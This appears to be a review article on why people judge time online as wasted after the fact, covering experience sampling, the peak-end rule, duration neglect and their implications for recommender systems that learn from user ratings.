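# Biases in retrospective judgments of whether time online was wasted

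## What does it mean to say that time online was wasted?

A retrospective judgment is a person's evaluation of an experience after it has ended. People often judge, for example, that an evening spent on social media feeds, videos or games was wasted, though some of them may well have enjoyed it at the time. Psychologists have measured the difference between feelings during an experience and later judgments of it since at least the early 1990s, at first with short film clips and painful medical procedures. The difference now also matters for recommender systems, the programs that choose which post or video each user sees next. These systems rely on some record of what people like, and records of how people felt at the time can conflict with records of their later judgments.

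### One evening, measured four times

Suppose a student opens Instagram at half past nine to answer a friend, which takes a minute. She then drifts into scrolling the feed and watching short videos, laughs at many of them and grows bored towards the end. She puts the phone down at ten past eleven, though she had meant to be asleep by half past ten.

Suppose that researchers question her four times, beginning this evening, and she answers honestly each time. At a quarter past ten she gets a prompt and rates how she feels as +2 on a scale from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good). When she closes the app, she gets another prompt and rates her regret about the session 5 out of 7. The next day she fills in a diary of the evening and gives the scrolling a 0 (neither good nor bad) on the first scale. A month later, in a survey, she agrees that social media is mostly a waste of her time.

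The first rating comes from experience sampling, in which researchers prompt people several times a day and ask what they are doing and how they feel. *Reporting Mobile Social Media Use* (Naab, Karnowski and Schlütz, 2019) describes a typical study, which sent 112 students at German universities three text messages a day at random times for two weeks, each with a link to a short form. Participants don't have to remember much or average anything, because the researchers average the answers afterwards. The method's weakness is that it can miss or delay reports of some moments. The students answered about 38 of their 42 forms, which is very good, but half of the answers came more than 13 minutes after the message, and no messages went out between ten at night and eight in the morning. That schedule would have missed the last seventy minutes of the evening described above.

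To get a rating just after a session, researchers have to send the question when the session ends rather than at random times. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, put an app on the Android phones of 21 people, mostly undergraduates. When participants left any of twelve chosen apps, it sent them a three-question form about regret, how meaningful the session had been, and whether they had spent more time than they intended. The study collected 1,445 rated sessions in a week. The median session lasted only 1.4 minutes, so a hundred-minute evening like the student's is far longer than most sessions such a study records.

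*A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) introduced the best-known diary procedure, the day reconstruction method. People go through the previous day's activities in order and rate each one. The order helps them recall what happened before they judge it. In the version that the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes, they rate twelve feelings, four positive and eight negative, from 0 ("not at all") to 6. Reports from 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling. This is encouraging, but those results came from other studies, so the comparison does not check each woman's diary against ratings she gave in the moment.

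The one-off survey is the cheapest and most common of the four methods. It usually produces a general judgment, which is a rating of a kind of activity with no particular occasion in mind. The other three methods produce ratings of particular moments or occasions. A rating of one occasion as a whole is called an episodic judgment.

### Why the four answers can differ

Part of the explanation is that the student answered four different questions: how she felt at a quarter past ten, whether she would rather have stopped, what the session was like as a whole, and what she thinks of social media. A person could be right about all four at once.

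Memory adds a second source of difference. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, point out that people answering a question about past feelings must retrieve those feelings accurately and then combine feelings spread over time into one answer. Neither step is needed for a question about present feelings. Leertouwer, Cramer and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback*, express this formally. They treat what a person remembers as an incomplete subset of what she experienced, and her later evaluation as some summary function of that subset. Either step can distort the result. The student may retrieve the boredom at the end more easily than the laughter at ten, and she may also give it more weight.

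Answering a general question takes much more work. Survey researchers describe answering a question in five steps, which Naab and colleagues set out: a person understands the question, recalls the relevant behaviour, judges or estimates from what she recalls, fits the estimate to the answer options, and edits it out of concern for how she will look. Recall is the hard part with phones, because people open the same apps so often and so briefly that they remember only a general pattern and estimate from that. In a survey, the students in the German study said how long they usually spent on YouTube at a time. Their answers were on average about twice as long as the times they reported during the following two weeks, a difference of some ten minutes. The two sets of answers cover different weeks, but Naab and colleagues put the survey first because a pilot had shown that two weeks of self-observation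 taught people to estimate better.

How far general answers reflect anything stable is disputed. Schwarz and Strack (1999) argued in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being* that people asked how happy or satisfied they are form a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so the setting of the question can shift the answer considerably. A critic on the blog Replication Index calls the evidence for this weak and selectively cited. Even if the critic is right, a general answer need not equal the average of the days it covers. In *Global Reports of Well-Being Overestimate Aggregated Daily States of Well-Being*, people's overall ratings of an ordinary two-week period were higher than the average of their daily ratings on every measure, from life satisfaction to nostalgia. This is the opposite of what one would expect from people who look back and see waste.

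The last of the five steps, editing, also affects answers to some questions more than others. In a press release carried by innovations-report, Schwarz remarked that it is terrible for parents to say they generally don't enjoy time with their children, but quite acceptable to admit that the children were a pain last night. Disapproval presumably has the opposite effect on answers about scrolling, where people may find it easier to confess in general terms that they waste time than to defend the habit.

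### Experienced and remembered utility

Economists use the word utility for how good an outcome is for a person, and for most of the last century they inferred it from choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, proposed to return to an older sense, in which utility means pleasure and pain. They start from instant utility, how good or bad one moment feels, with a natural zero where it feels neither good nor bad. If $u(t)$ is that value at time $t$, and an experience lasts from time 0 to time $T$, then its total is

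$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt,$$

the area between the curve of feeling and the zero line, with stretches below the line counting as negative. Here the name for this sum is experienced utility: how good or bad an experience feels while it happens, added up over its duration. (Kahneman and colleagues call the sum "total utility" and use "experienced utility" for the whole family of pleasure-and-pain measures.)

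They derive the formula from a few conditions. Adding a neutral stretch to an experience leaves its total unchanged. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total. If two experiences each improve by the same amount for the same length of time, their ranking doesn't change. The total of two experiences joined end to end is the sum of their separate totals. Together with some technical conditions, these imply the integral. A weaker set, which does not assume that people can measure differences between feelings, implies the integral of a rescaled feeling $v(u(t))$, where $v$ never decreases and $v(0) = 0$.

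The result implies that the order of moments in an evening online makes no difference, so a dull ending counts for no more than a dull beginning. It also implies that the evening's length always counts.

If the student's first hour felt like +2, the next half hour like +1 and the last ten minutes like −1, the sum is 120 + 30 − 10 = 140 point-minutes, or an average of 1.4. Remembered utility is how good or bad she later judges the whole experience to have been, such as the 0 in her diary. Researchers usually compare such a rating with the average of the moments and call the difference the memory-experience gap, which for her is −1.4. Using the average puts both numbers on one scale but leaves out the length of the evening, so ten minutes at 1.4, also rated 0, would give the same gap. Kahneman and colleagues report that later ratings also largely leave out length and follow the most intense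 moment and the last one, a pattern known as the peak-end rule.

On a happiness scale that runs from 0 to 6, no number means "neither good nor bad", and every additional minute rated above 0 would raise the sum, however tedious it was. Such ratings support statements about averages, but a sum over time needs something more, such as a decision about where neutral lies.

### What "wasted" adds to a rating

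The student could rate every minute of her evening online as pleasant and still call it a waste, because calling time wasted means judging that it could have been better spent. Ahmed and colleagues include the same kind of comparison in their definition of regret, in which a person compares what she did with an imagined alternative and concludes that acting differently would have been preferable. Economists call the value of the best alternative the opportunity cost.

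Their results fit this reading fairly well. Session length alone predicted regret with a coefficient of 0.36. The gap between the time people had intended to spend and the time they felt they had spent predicted it with a coefficient of 0.76, and when the model included both, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. People also regretted sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. more than daytime sessions of the same length, as one would expect if these compete with sleep. Regret also tended to be higher for sessions that followed work apps such as Outlook, but the evidence was too weak to rule out no effect.

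There is reason to discount the main comparison somewhat. The phone logged how long each session lasted, but people reported the intention gap themselves, on the same form and within seconds of reporting their regret. Someone who already feels bad about a session is likely to say that it ran over. The sample was also small, and one participant supplied 17 per cent of the sessions.

Whether the time was wasted also depends on which alternative it is compared with. The student's 140 point-minutes exceed the 100 she would have got from a hundred minutes with a novel she enjoyed at +1 throughout, but fall 60 short of the 200 from an equally long phone call with a friend at +2. If she would really have spent the time watching repeats on the sofa, the call is not a realistic alternative and the charge of waste seems unfair. Sleep is harder to compare because it has hardly any felt moments of its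 own and its benefits come the next day, so counting it means adding over a longer period. Kahneman and colleagues allow for this, and their own example of an extended outcome is a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. But somebody has to decide when the evening ends, and that decision can determine whether it counts as wasted.

People may judge an evening online as wasted for reasons other than how it felt. Someone can be perfectly comfortable all evening and still break a promise to themselves to finish an essay. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, sessions that people found meaningful were only slightly less likely to bring regret (a correlation of −0.18), which suggests that people were judging by more than one standard.

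### Biased compared with what?

A retrospective judgment is biased if it departs systematically from a correct value, so a claim of bias is meaningless unless that value is specified. Researchers on the subject use two benchmarks for the correct value, often without saying which.

One benchmark is the sum of a person's feelings at each moment, the integral above. By this benchmark, a later rating is wrong whenever it ranks a worse sequence of feelings above a better one. The sum is appealing because researchers can estimate it by asking people to judge only the present. But Kahneman and colleagues attach a condition that later users tend to forget. The theory applies where "a separate value judgment" has already made felt experience the relevant standard, and they say that felt experience does not cover everything people care about.

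The other benchmark is the judgment the person herself would make if she knew how each part of the evening had felt, how long it had lasted, what she could have done instead and what came of it. Researchers cannot observe this judgment directly, but they can move people towards it. Leertouwer and colleagues examine a practice in clinical psychology in which patients record their moods for some weeks and then receive a summary, in the hope that their own account will come closer to an "ideal" summary of a representative set of experiences. These records cover feelings but not what the patients could have done instead. Similarly, Ahmed and colleagues showed 16 participants a dashboard of their own usage before asking which sessions they regretted most.

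The two benchmarks can give different results. Someone who calls an evening wasted because she believes it took three hours, when it took one and a half, is mistaken by either benchmark. A student who knows that she had a hundred mostly pleasant minutes, but calls them wasted because she wanted to sleep, is mistaken only if the right standard is the sum of her feelings that evening. If the standard is what she would say with all the facts, she may be right, and her pleasant ratings would be incomplete. The choice between the benchmarks depends on what a person's interests are, which a later section discusses.

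### Why recommender systems inherit the problem

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their behaviour, ratings or answers, so that a system can act on it. Most of the data are behaviour, such as clicks and watch time, which are plentiful and free. They record choices, and so the kind of utility that economists infer from what people choose. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the risk of relying on choices with a patient who has severe amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. He forgets the shock each time, so each morning he is equally likely to use either toaster, and an observer who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good.

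The usual way to find out whether users were satisfied is to ask them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou does this. Once a user has watched at least seven seconds of a video, or half of it, a small box may appear below with the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and the answers satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. The designers justify the question by the theory of experienced utility, which concerns how an experience feels as it happens. But the answer only partly measures that feeling, because a user who taps "satisfied" is already evaluating the video, and may be doing so halfway through. Li and colleagues show that satisfied users also watched and interacted more than they usually did. This is limited support for the questionnaire,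 which exists because the company doubts that such behaviour reflects satisfaction.

The learning step itself is indifferent to these distinctions. Li and colleagues start from pairs in which a user $u$ preferred one video, $x^+$, to another, $x^-$. The system gives each video a score $r$ for that user and assumes that

$$P(x^+ \succ x^- \mid u) = \sigma\big(r(u,x^+) - r(u,x^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the system until the pairs it has seen become likely, with a penalty for straying too far from a reference model trained on behaviour. If the pairs come from ratings during the video, $r$ approximates momentary enjoyment. If they come from next-day regret, it approximates a verdict. Nothing in the formula shows which of the two the system has learned.

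Answers are also scarce. Kuaishou asks users the question on about 0.5 per cent of views, and they click on fewer than 2 per cent of the questionnaires, so fewer than one view in ten thousand yields an answer. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with the weekly surveys that a team ran on a news recommender it had built for research. The team had kept the surveys short and wanted them for learning about "passive" users, whose behaviour is little guide to their satisfaction. The users who do answer may differ from those who don't.

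Even a few answers from users can be useful. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that on the film site MovieLens, a member's single guess at how she would rate a film predicted her later rating better than all the machine signals combined, and that adding the guess to those signals cut the forecasting error by a quarter. Because the test predicted later ratings, it shows that people can foresee their own verdicts on films, but not whether they can foresee how much they will enjoy watching them.

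## How does memory turn an experience into a single judgment?

The student in the example gave her evening a 0 in the diary, although her feelings during it averaged 1.4. If she had averaged only the best stretch (+2) and the last ten minutes (−1), she would have given it 0.5, which is much closer to what she wrote. Later ratings that fit this pattern follow the peak-end rule. This rule usually goes together with duration neglect, the finding that the length of an experience has little effect on how people later rate it.

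### Adding and averaging

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, contrast two ways of getting from many moments to one judgment. A person might replay the experience like a film and add up how it felt, which gives its experienced utility. Or she might look through a few remembered snapshots and average them. If $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the ratings of successive blocks of equal length, averaging gives

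$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i u_i \ \text{ with } \ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

The condition that the weights $w_i$ sum to 1 is what makes length drop out. However long the experience lasts, there is the same amount of weight to share among its moments, so an extra minute can only take weight away from the others. A plain average gives every block the weight $1/n$. The peak-end rule gives half the weight to the most intense block (the one furthest from neutral, which in a painful experience is the worst), half to the last, and none to anything else:

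$$\text{peak-end score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(u_{\text{peak}} + u_n).$$

There is a strong case that adding up the moments is the correct way to judge an experience, at least a painful one. Fredrickson and Kahneman ask the reader to imagine a series of painful daily injections. Anyone who agrees that nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of the eighth and ninth has accepted adding. It follows that another moment of pain can only make an experience worse and another moment of pleasure can only make it better, a principle they call temporal monotonicity. Judging an experience by its average moment can violate this principle.

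### Two sessions of videos

A hypothetical viewer rates her enjoyment of short videos every five minutes, from 0 (neutral) to 10 (the best possible). In session A, her ratings are 5, 8 and 7, and she stops after 15 minutes. Session B starts with the same three ratings but continues with 6, 4 and 2. The table gives the scores session B would have if she stopped after each rating, so the 15-minute row is session A.

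| Stops after | Last block | Sum | Plain average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 minutes | 8 | 13 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 15 minutes (session A) | 7 | 20 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| 20 minutes | 6 | 26 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 25 minutes | 4 | 30 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 minutes (session B) | 2 | 32 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Every block is pleasant, so the sum rises throughout, from 20 at the end of session A to 32 at the end of session B. The peak-end score falls from 7.5 to 5. If her memory follows the rule, she will think session A the better of the two, although session B contains all of it and a further quarter of an hour of milder pleasure. (The comparison leaves out whatever else she could have done with that quarter of an hour.)

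The plain average also puts session A ahead, by 6.7 to 5.3. A preference for A therefore shows that she isn't adding, but it doesn't show that the peak and the end have any special weight. Showing that would require changing only the order of the blocks. Session B reversed runs 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 5. Its sum and average are the same, but its peak-end score is 6.5 instead of 5. Most of the well-known experiments are more like comparing A with B than comparing B with its reversal, which limits what they can establish.

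### More pain, and a better memory of it

In the earliest demonstration, Varey and Kahneman showed participants discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant episode, such as exposure to loud drilling, and asked how bad the whole episode had been. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only added five more minutes of discomfort. The peak and the end together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in these judgments, and length added only 3 per cent. But the participants were looking at a few numbers on a page, which is quite unlike remembering their own experience.

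Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, therefore had people go through such a pair. Thirty-two male students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. They held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then for another 30 while the experimenters, without telling them, warmed the water by about one degree, so that it still hurt, but less. Some students had the long trial first and others the short one, with a seven-minute personality questionnaire in between. They expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, even though it contained all the pain of the short one plus 30 seconds of milder pain. When another 37 people did the experiment without reporting their discomfort during the trials, 24 made the same choice, so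 the reporting does not explain the result.

The students' running reports, which they gave by turning a dial from 0 to 14, help to explain who chose what. After 60 seconds discomfort stood at about 8.4 in both trials. In the last half-minute of the long trial it fell by 2.65 on average, but not for everyone. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief and split six to five in favour of the short one. For them both trials had about the same peak and the same end, so the rule predicts a tie. (A plain average predicts a tie too.)

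Pleasant experiences gave a similar but weaker result. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed 32 students film clips without a plot, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier, a puppy playing with a flower) and some horrible (an amputation, victims of the Holocaust). Each clip had a short version of about half a minute and a long version roughly three times that length, and each student saw half the clips short and half long. While watching, students moved a slider to show how they felt. Afterwards they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line. Tripling the length of a pleasant clip raised its overall rating from 50 to 53 on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Two pleasant clips even got lower ratings in their long versions. The puppy fell from 34 to 30, and a film of waves breaking on a beach fell from 51 to 45, although viewers' feelings about the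 waves stayed above neutral until the end. Each version had only 16 viewers, so the result for either clip alone is weak evidence.

The longer versions of the horrible clips did get worse ratings, 65 against 55. This is compatible with duration neglect, which claims that length has little effect beyond changing how people feel during the experience, and the horrible clips felt worse the longer they went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman took the peak and the end into account, the remaining correlation between length and overall rating was −0.02 for the horrible clips and 0.06 for the pleasant ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They warn that each student's correlations are based on only six clips, but the average over all students is more trustworthy.

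Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 outpatients to a normal colonoscopy or to a modified one, in which the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, to make the ending gentler. Patients rated their pain every minute from 0 to 10, and over the last three minutes it averaged 1.7 in the modified group and 2.5 in the other. When the drugs had worn off, the modified group rated the total discomfort 4.4 on a 10-centimetre line, against 4.9 for the others, and ranked the procedure slightly more favourably against other unpleasant experiences such as a visit to the dentist.

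The difference is real but small, about a fifth of the standard deviation between patients. The modified procedure lasted only about a minute longer on average, so the trial tested a gentler ending more than a longer examination. Redelmeier and colleagues also hoped that a better memory would bring patients back for later examinations. After a median of 5.3 years, 53 per cent of the modified group and 48 per cent of the others had returned, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found an effect on returning only after adjusting for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and its findings, and the estimate was then very imprecise, with an increase in the odds of anywhere from 2 to 96 per cent.

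### People often know the length and ignore it

The evidence mostly suggests that this happens when people combine what they remember into a judgment, not because memory loses track of time. On average, the students in the cold-water experiment correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, although six had it the wrong way round and nine noticed no difference. Their choices were almost unrelated to how they compared the lengths (a correlation of 0.16) but closely related to how they compared the overall discomfort (0.80). After comparing the lengths, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The film viewers could also tell long clips from short ones, although they guessed that the long ones were twice as long when they were three times as long.

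Kahneman and colleagues conclude that duration neglect is caused by a lack of attention to duration. People know how long an experience lasted and would agree that its length is important, but they do not think of it when they judge how bad the experience was. The researchers also doubt that the students who chose the long trial would have turned down a dry towel after 60 seconds, because the offer would have made them realize that the extra half-minute meant more pain.

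Most of the students wrongly remembered the long trial as less cold at its coldest point than the short one. They seem to have liked the long trial better in retrospect and adjusted the details to match.

Fredrickson and Kahneman ran a second study that shows what can happen when even the snapshots have faded. Ninety-six students watched the same clips and ranked them at the end of the session. Half had known from the start that they would do this, while the other half had to rely on memory. Among those relying on memory, the correlation between length and ranking for the horrible clips was about half as large (0.12 against 0.24), though the difference was only marginally significant. The order of the pleasant clips also changed. The puppy and the penguins moved up, and the waves and a flight over an African landscape moved down. Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest that these students no longer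 had the original feeling to go by, so they judged the idea of each clip from the short description on the ranking sheet. A puppy playing with a flower sounds nicer than waves breaking on a beach, even if the waves were nicer to watch. Someone asked the next morning about "an evening of scrolling" may likewise be judging that description rather than how the evening felt.

Researchers also dispute how much of the memory-experience gap comes from memory. *The "Memory-Experience Gap" for Affect Does Not Reflect a General Memory Bias* reports a study that followed 399 people for a week and measured their feelings over periods of different lengths and their later memory of those feelings. Ratings of longer periods, such as the whole week, were higher than ratings of shorter ones. On this account, people summarise long periods differently from short ones, so comparing a weekly rating with an average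 of momentary ratings makes this difference look like faulty recall. If that is right, part of the gap would remain even in someone with a perfect memory.

### Does the plain average do just as well?

There is good evidence that the length of an experience has little effect on how people judge it afterward, but it is less clear whether the peak and the end count more than other moments. In the cold-water trials and the colonoscopies, the milder ending also lowered the average discomfort, so someone who judged by the average would have preferred the same trial and remembered the same procedure as less unpleasant. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the average feeling during each clip and found that it added no information beyond the peak and the end. They kept the peak and the end because a measure based on two moments was simpler.

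In the colonoscopy trial, patients' later ratings of total discomfort correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with pain at the worst moment (0.44), pain in the last three minutes (0.33) or the length of the procedure (0.10). Sedation doesn't seem to explain the weak result for length, since the correlation was 0.01 among patients who had no anaesthetic. These figures are not quite a fair test of the peak-end rule, which combines the worst moment with the end, but they give no sign that patients forgot the rest of the examination. Pain in the middle three minutes predicted the later rating better than pain in the last three.

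*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 174 effect sizes. The peak and end of an experience together correlated 0.58 with later ratings of it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). That is a large effect by the standards of psychology, but it accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. The overall average predicted the ratings about as well. The first moment, the least intense moment, the trend of the experience and its variability were weaker predictors. Duration had essentially no effect.

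The average and the peak-end score usually predict what people will later say about equally well, and the table suggests why. The two columns are never more than 1.5 points apart, and in the last four rows never more than 0.8, because the peak and the end are part of the average and neighbouring moments tend to feel alike. The scores differ more when one moment is very different from the rest. Half an hour of dull videos with one very funny stretch (2, 2, 8, 2, 2, 2) averages 3 but has a peak-end score of 5. A pleasant half hour that turns flat at the end (6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 0) averages 5 but has a peak-end score of 3. Someone who remembered these sessions by the peak-end rule would rate the first higher, although the second was more pleasant on average. In sessions without such a moment, the peak-end score is a fair measure of how pleasant the time was on average, though it doesn't reflect how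 long the session lasted.

The drilling-noise series is the best evidence in these founding studies that the peak and the end affect judgments beyond their contribution to the average. The series 2, 5, 8 and 2, 5, 8, 4 have similar averages, 5 and 4.75, but their peak-end scores are 8 and 6. Participants judged the longer series much less unpleasant, as the peak-end rule predicts, although they were again reading someone else's numbers.

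People's judgments of longer, more ordinary stretches of life follow their average feeling more closely than the peak-end rule. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) review this research in the introduction to their survey of hospital patients, *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*. When people rated whole days, the best predictor was their average feeling, weighted by how long each activity lasted, and they largely ignored how the day ended. The average was also the best predictor of how happy people remembered being on holidays of two to sixteen days. Li and colleagues conclude that the peak-end rule predicts better, relative to the average, as experiences become more intense and easier to divide into parts. An evening of videos is clearly divided into parts but rarely intense, so it's hard to say in advance which would better predict how someone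 judges it.

### When length and pleasure do count

People often see pleasant and unpleasant things mixed together online, such as a joke next to a war report. In a study presented on a conference poster, Li and Lapate showed sixty students sequences of four to seven very short clips, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and asked how each sequence as a whole had made them feel. The ratings showed a peak-end effect, which came mainly from the negative side, but no duration neglect, because clips that lasted longer within a sequence counted for more. A time-weighted average would give the same result, so this does not imply that people rate a longer session more highly simply because it is longer. When students remembered the unpleasant clips as taking up more of a sequence than they had, their overall ratings were further from the time-weighted average.

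Evidence for the rule is mixed when experiences are purely pleasant. Do, Rupert and Wolford found that children given a chocolate bar and then bubblegum were less happy than children given only the chocolate. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tried to repeat this in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the first, people given a Mars bar rated their satisfaction 5.72 out of 7, and those given a Mars bar and then a lollipop rated it 5.76. Mah and Bernstein calculated that the data favoured no effect over an effect by 12 to 1. People rated the gifts immediately and without eating them, so they had hardly anything to remember, which makes the experiment a weak test for half an hour of videos. But the result is a reason not to assume that a small extra pleasure always spoils the memory of a larger one,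 as the rule implies for session B. The studies of meals that Li and colleagues review show clear duration neglect but very little effect of the peak or the end.

Some evidence supports the other side. Mah and Bernstein describe a study in which people read about an invented life that ended suddenly while it was very happy. Participants rated it better than the same life with five extra years that were pleasant but less happy. This is the same comparison as session A with session B, but over a lifetime, though the participants only imagined the lives.

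The last moment of an experience seems to weigh heavily in people's judgment only if they see it as an ending. In an earlier experiment by Fredrickson, participants talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Those who believed they would not meet again had a view of the whole relationship that closely matched how they had felt during the last conversation. There was no such match for participants who expected to continue another day. It is unclear whether people see putting down a phone for ten minutes as an ending.

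Back (2025) found that peak and end effects on ratings of well-being also varied with whether the later question was global or more specific, and with whether the "peak" and the "end" referred to a moment, a day or a week. Li and colleagues cite evidence that an episode's length can regain its influence when something draws attention to it, or when people think of the episode as one extended event with a clear beginning and end. Asking for a comparison is not enough, since the students in the cold-water experiment compared two trials and still ignored the difference in length. Fredrickson and Kahneman supposed that one would have to point to the time explicitly. Phones now do this routinely with screen-time totals, so a person who has just read that she spent three hours on an app may give length more weight than the film viewers did.

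## Do the peak-end rule and duration neglect hold for feeds, videos and games?

Games are good for testing the peak-end rule because an experimenter can move the hard parts around without making the game longer or harder overall. In the cold-water and colonoscopy experiments, by contrast, changing the ending also changed the average discomfort. Gutwin, Rooke and colleagues rearranged three simple games and asked players to compare the versions (*Peak-End Effects on Player Experience in Casual Games*, 2016).

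### The same game in a different order

The clearest result came from a matching game similar to Bejeweled. Players had five seconds per screen to click as many groups of same-coloured tiles as they could. Screens with many large groups were easy, and screens with a few small groups were hard. Every version had 15 screens and the same total number of tiles to clear, but one put easy screens in the middle and at the end, another put hard screens there, and a third kept the difficulty constant. Twelve people compared the versions two at a time, playing both and then saying which had been more fun and which they would rather play again. Each person made every comparison twice, which gave 24 answers to each question for each pair of versions. Players preferred the version with the easy middle and end to the one with the hard middle and end by 19 to 5 on fun and by 18 to 6 on playing again.

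These figures slightly overstate the certainty of the result, because the statistical test treats the 24 answers as independent although they came from 12 people. Players did not find the version with the easy ending reliably more fun than the version with constant difficulty.

The same 12 people played a second game, in which they clicked on 15 "germs" that were either large and close to the cursor or small and far away. The order made no difference to fun, with the votes split 12 to 12. The vote was 15 to 9 for replaying the version with the easy middle and end, but that difference could be due to chance. Gutwin and colleagues suggest that difficulty hardly affected how the game felt because every click brought the same progress, whatever the target. In the matching game, it was satisfying to clear most of an easy screen.

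The third game was a shootout against a computer-controlled spaceship. The researchers first found the level at which each of 12 players was evenly matched with the computer. The players then played pairs of games that were exact reversals of each other, such as easy rounds followed by even ones and even rounds followed by easy ones. Another pair replaced the easy rounds with ones that were too hard. This comparison isolates order best, and it showed no effect on fun. Seven players preferred ending on easy rounds and five preferred ending on even ones, while players split six to six on the pair with the hard opponent. But 12 players are too few to rule out a real preference. If 70 per cent of all players preferred one order, a test of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

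The order affected judgments of difficulty more reliably. In the matching game and the germ game, players found the version with a hard middle and end more challenging than the version with an easy middle and end. In the shootout, 10 of 12 players found the game that ended on even rounds more challenging than the one that ended on easy rounds, although the votes for the hard opponent split seven to five. The peak and the end may therefore affect how people remember whatever varied during the game, and affect how much fun they remember having only when that variation made the game more or less fun to play.

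Nobody rated their enjoyment while playing, so versions with the same tiles and opponents may still have differed in total enjoyment. The first two games also changed the middle and the end together. Gutwin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cockburn and others that tried to separate the two by having people set sliders on a series of pages. People preferred a series with little work in the middle and at the end to one with a lot of work in both places, but showed no reliable preference when only the middle or only the end differed. Gutwin and colleagues also mention gambling research that found strong peak-end effects in how people judged a run of slot machine results. Slot machines may be closer to feeds than tile puzzles are, because in both slot machines and feeds most of what comes up is dull and a little of it is exciting.

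### Feeds end when the user stops

The experimenters decided how these games would end. A feed has no last screen, so users decide when to stop, and they presumably tend to do so once the feed is less interesting than whatever they could do next. If so, the last minutes would usually be among the worst of the session, and users whose memories followed the peak-end rule would remember the session as worse than it was on average. This is an inference from the rule, and I know of nothing that establishes it.

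The table shows what would follow for a hypothetical viewer who rates her enjoyment from 0 to 10 every five minutes and puts her phone down once her rating falls to 2.

| Session | Ratings | Sum | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good throughout, stops when bored | 7, 8, 7, 6, 2 | 30 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| The same, but her bus arrives | 7, 8, 7, 6 | 28 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| One very funny video, stops when bored | 3, 3, 8, 3, 2 | 19 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

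By the peak-end score, the session that the bus cut short was better than the one she ended herself, although she lost five mildly pleasant minutes. The good session and the mostly dull one also come out equal. If she always stops when her enjoyment falls to some level $c$, the score becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(u_{\text{peak}} + c),$$

so only the best moment distinguishes one session from another. For sessions that people end themselves, the peak-end score may therefore be a poorer guide to average enjoyment than it was in the experiments described earlier.

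There is some evidence that people stop when they get bored. In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) put a tracking app on the Android phones of 29 young people in South Korea, nearly all students, for a week. One participant described looking through Instagram's suggested posts on every visit, staying if something was interesting and otherwise leaving at once. In interviews after Ahmed and colleagues' study, one person complained that a blocking app interrupted them before they got bored enough to stop, and that they then kept scrolling.

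Other participants did not stop when their interest faded. One kept browsing YouTube videos after seeing the same thumbnails several times. Another planned to watch one short video before bed but stayed up late because the next one was always short too. A participant in the study by Ahmed and colleagues opened her phone to relax before sleep and suddenly found that two hours had passed. A session like hers may also end badly, but because she sees how much time has passed and not because the videos got worse. If she learns the time at the last moment, the session's length could affect her memory of it even if she otherwise neglects duration.

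### What people were doing by the end

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, recorded activity within sessions more closely. For a week, their app took a screenshot every five seconds during a sample of phone sessions by 17 adults in the United States. A language model, GPT-4o, sorted 34,313 screenshots from Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit into activities such as messaging, searching and viewing recommended posts. Its labels matched human coders' about four times in five. At eight each evening, participants looked through the screenshots of each session and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they regretted that session.

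People most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended posts or comment threads, and least regretted sessions of messaging or searching. On Instagram, they tended to start with messages and posts from accounts they followed, then turned increasingly to recommended posts after about a minute. On Reddit, they moved from the feed into comment threads. Sessions on both apps thus drifted towards the activities people regretted most. TikTok sessions showed no such drift because recommended videos made up most of them from the start.

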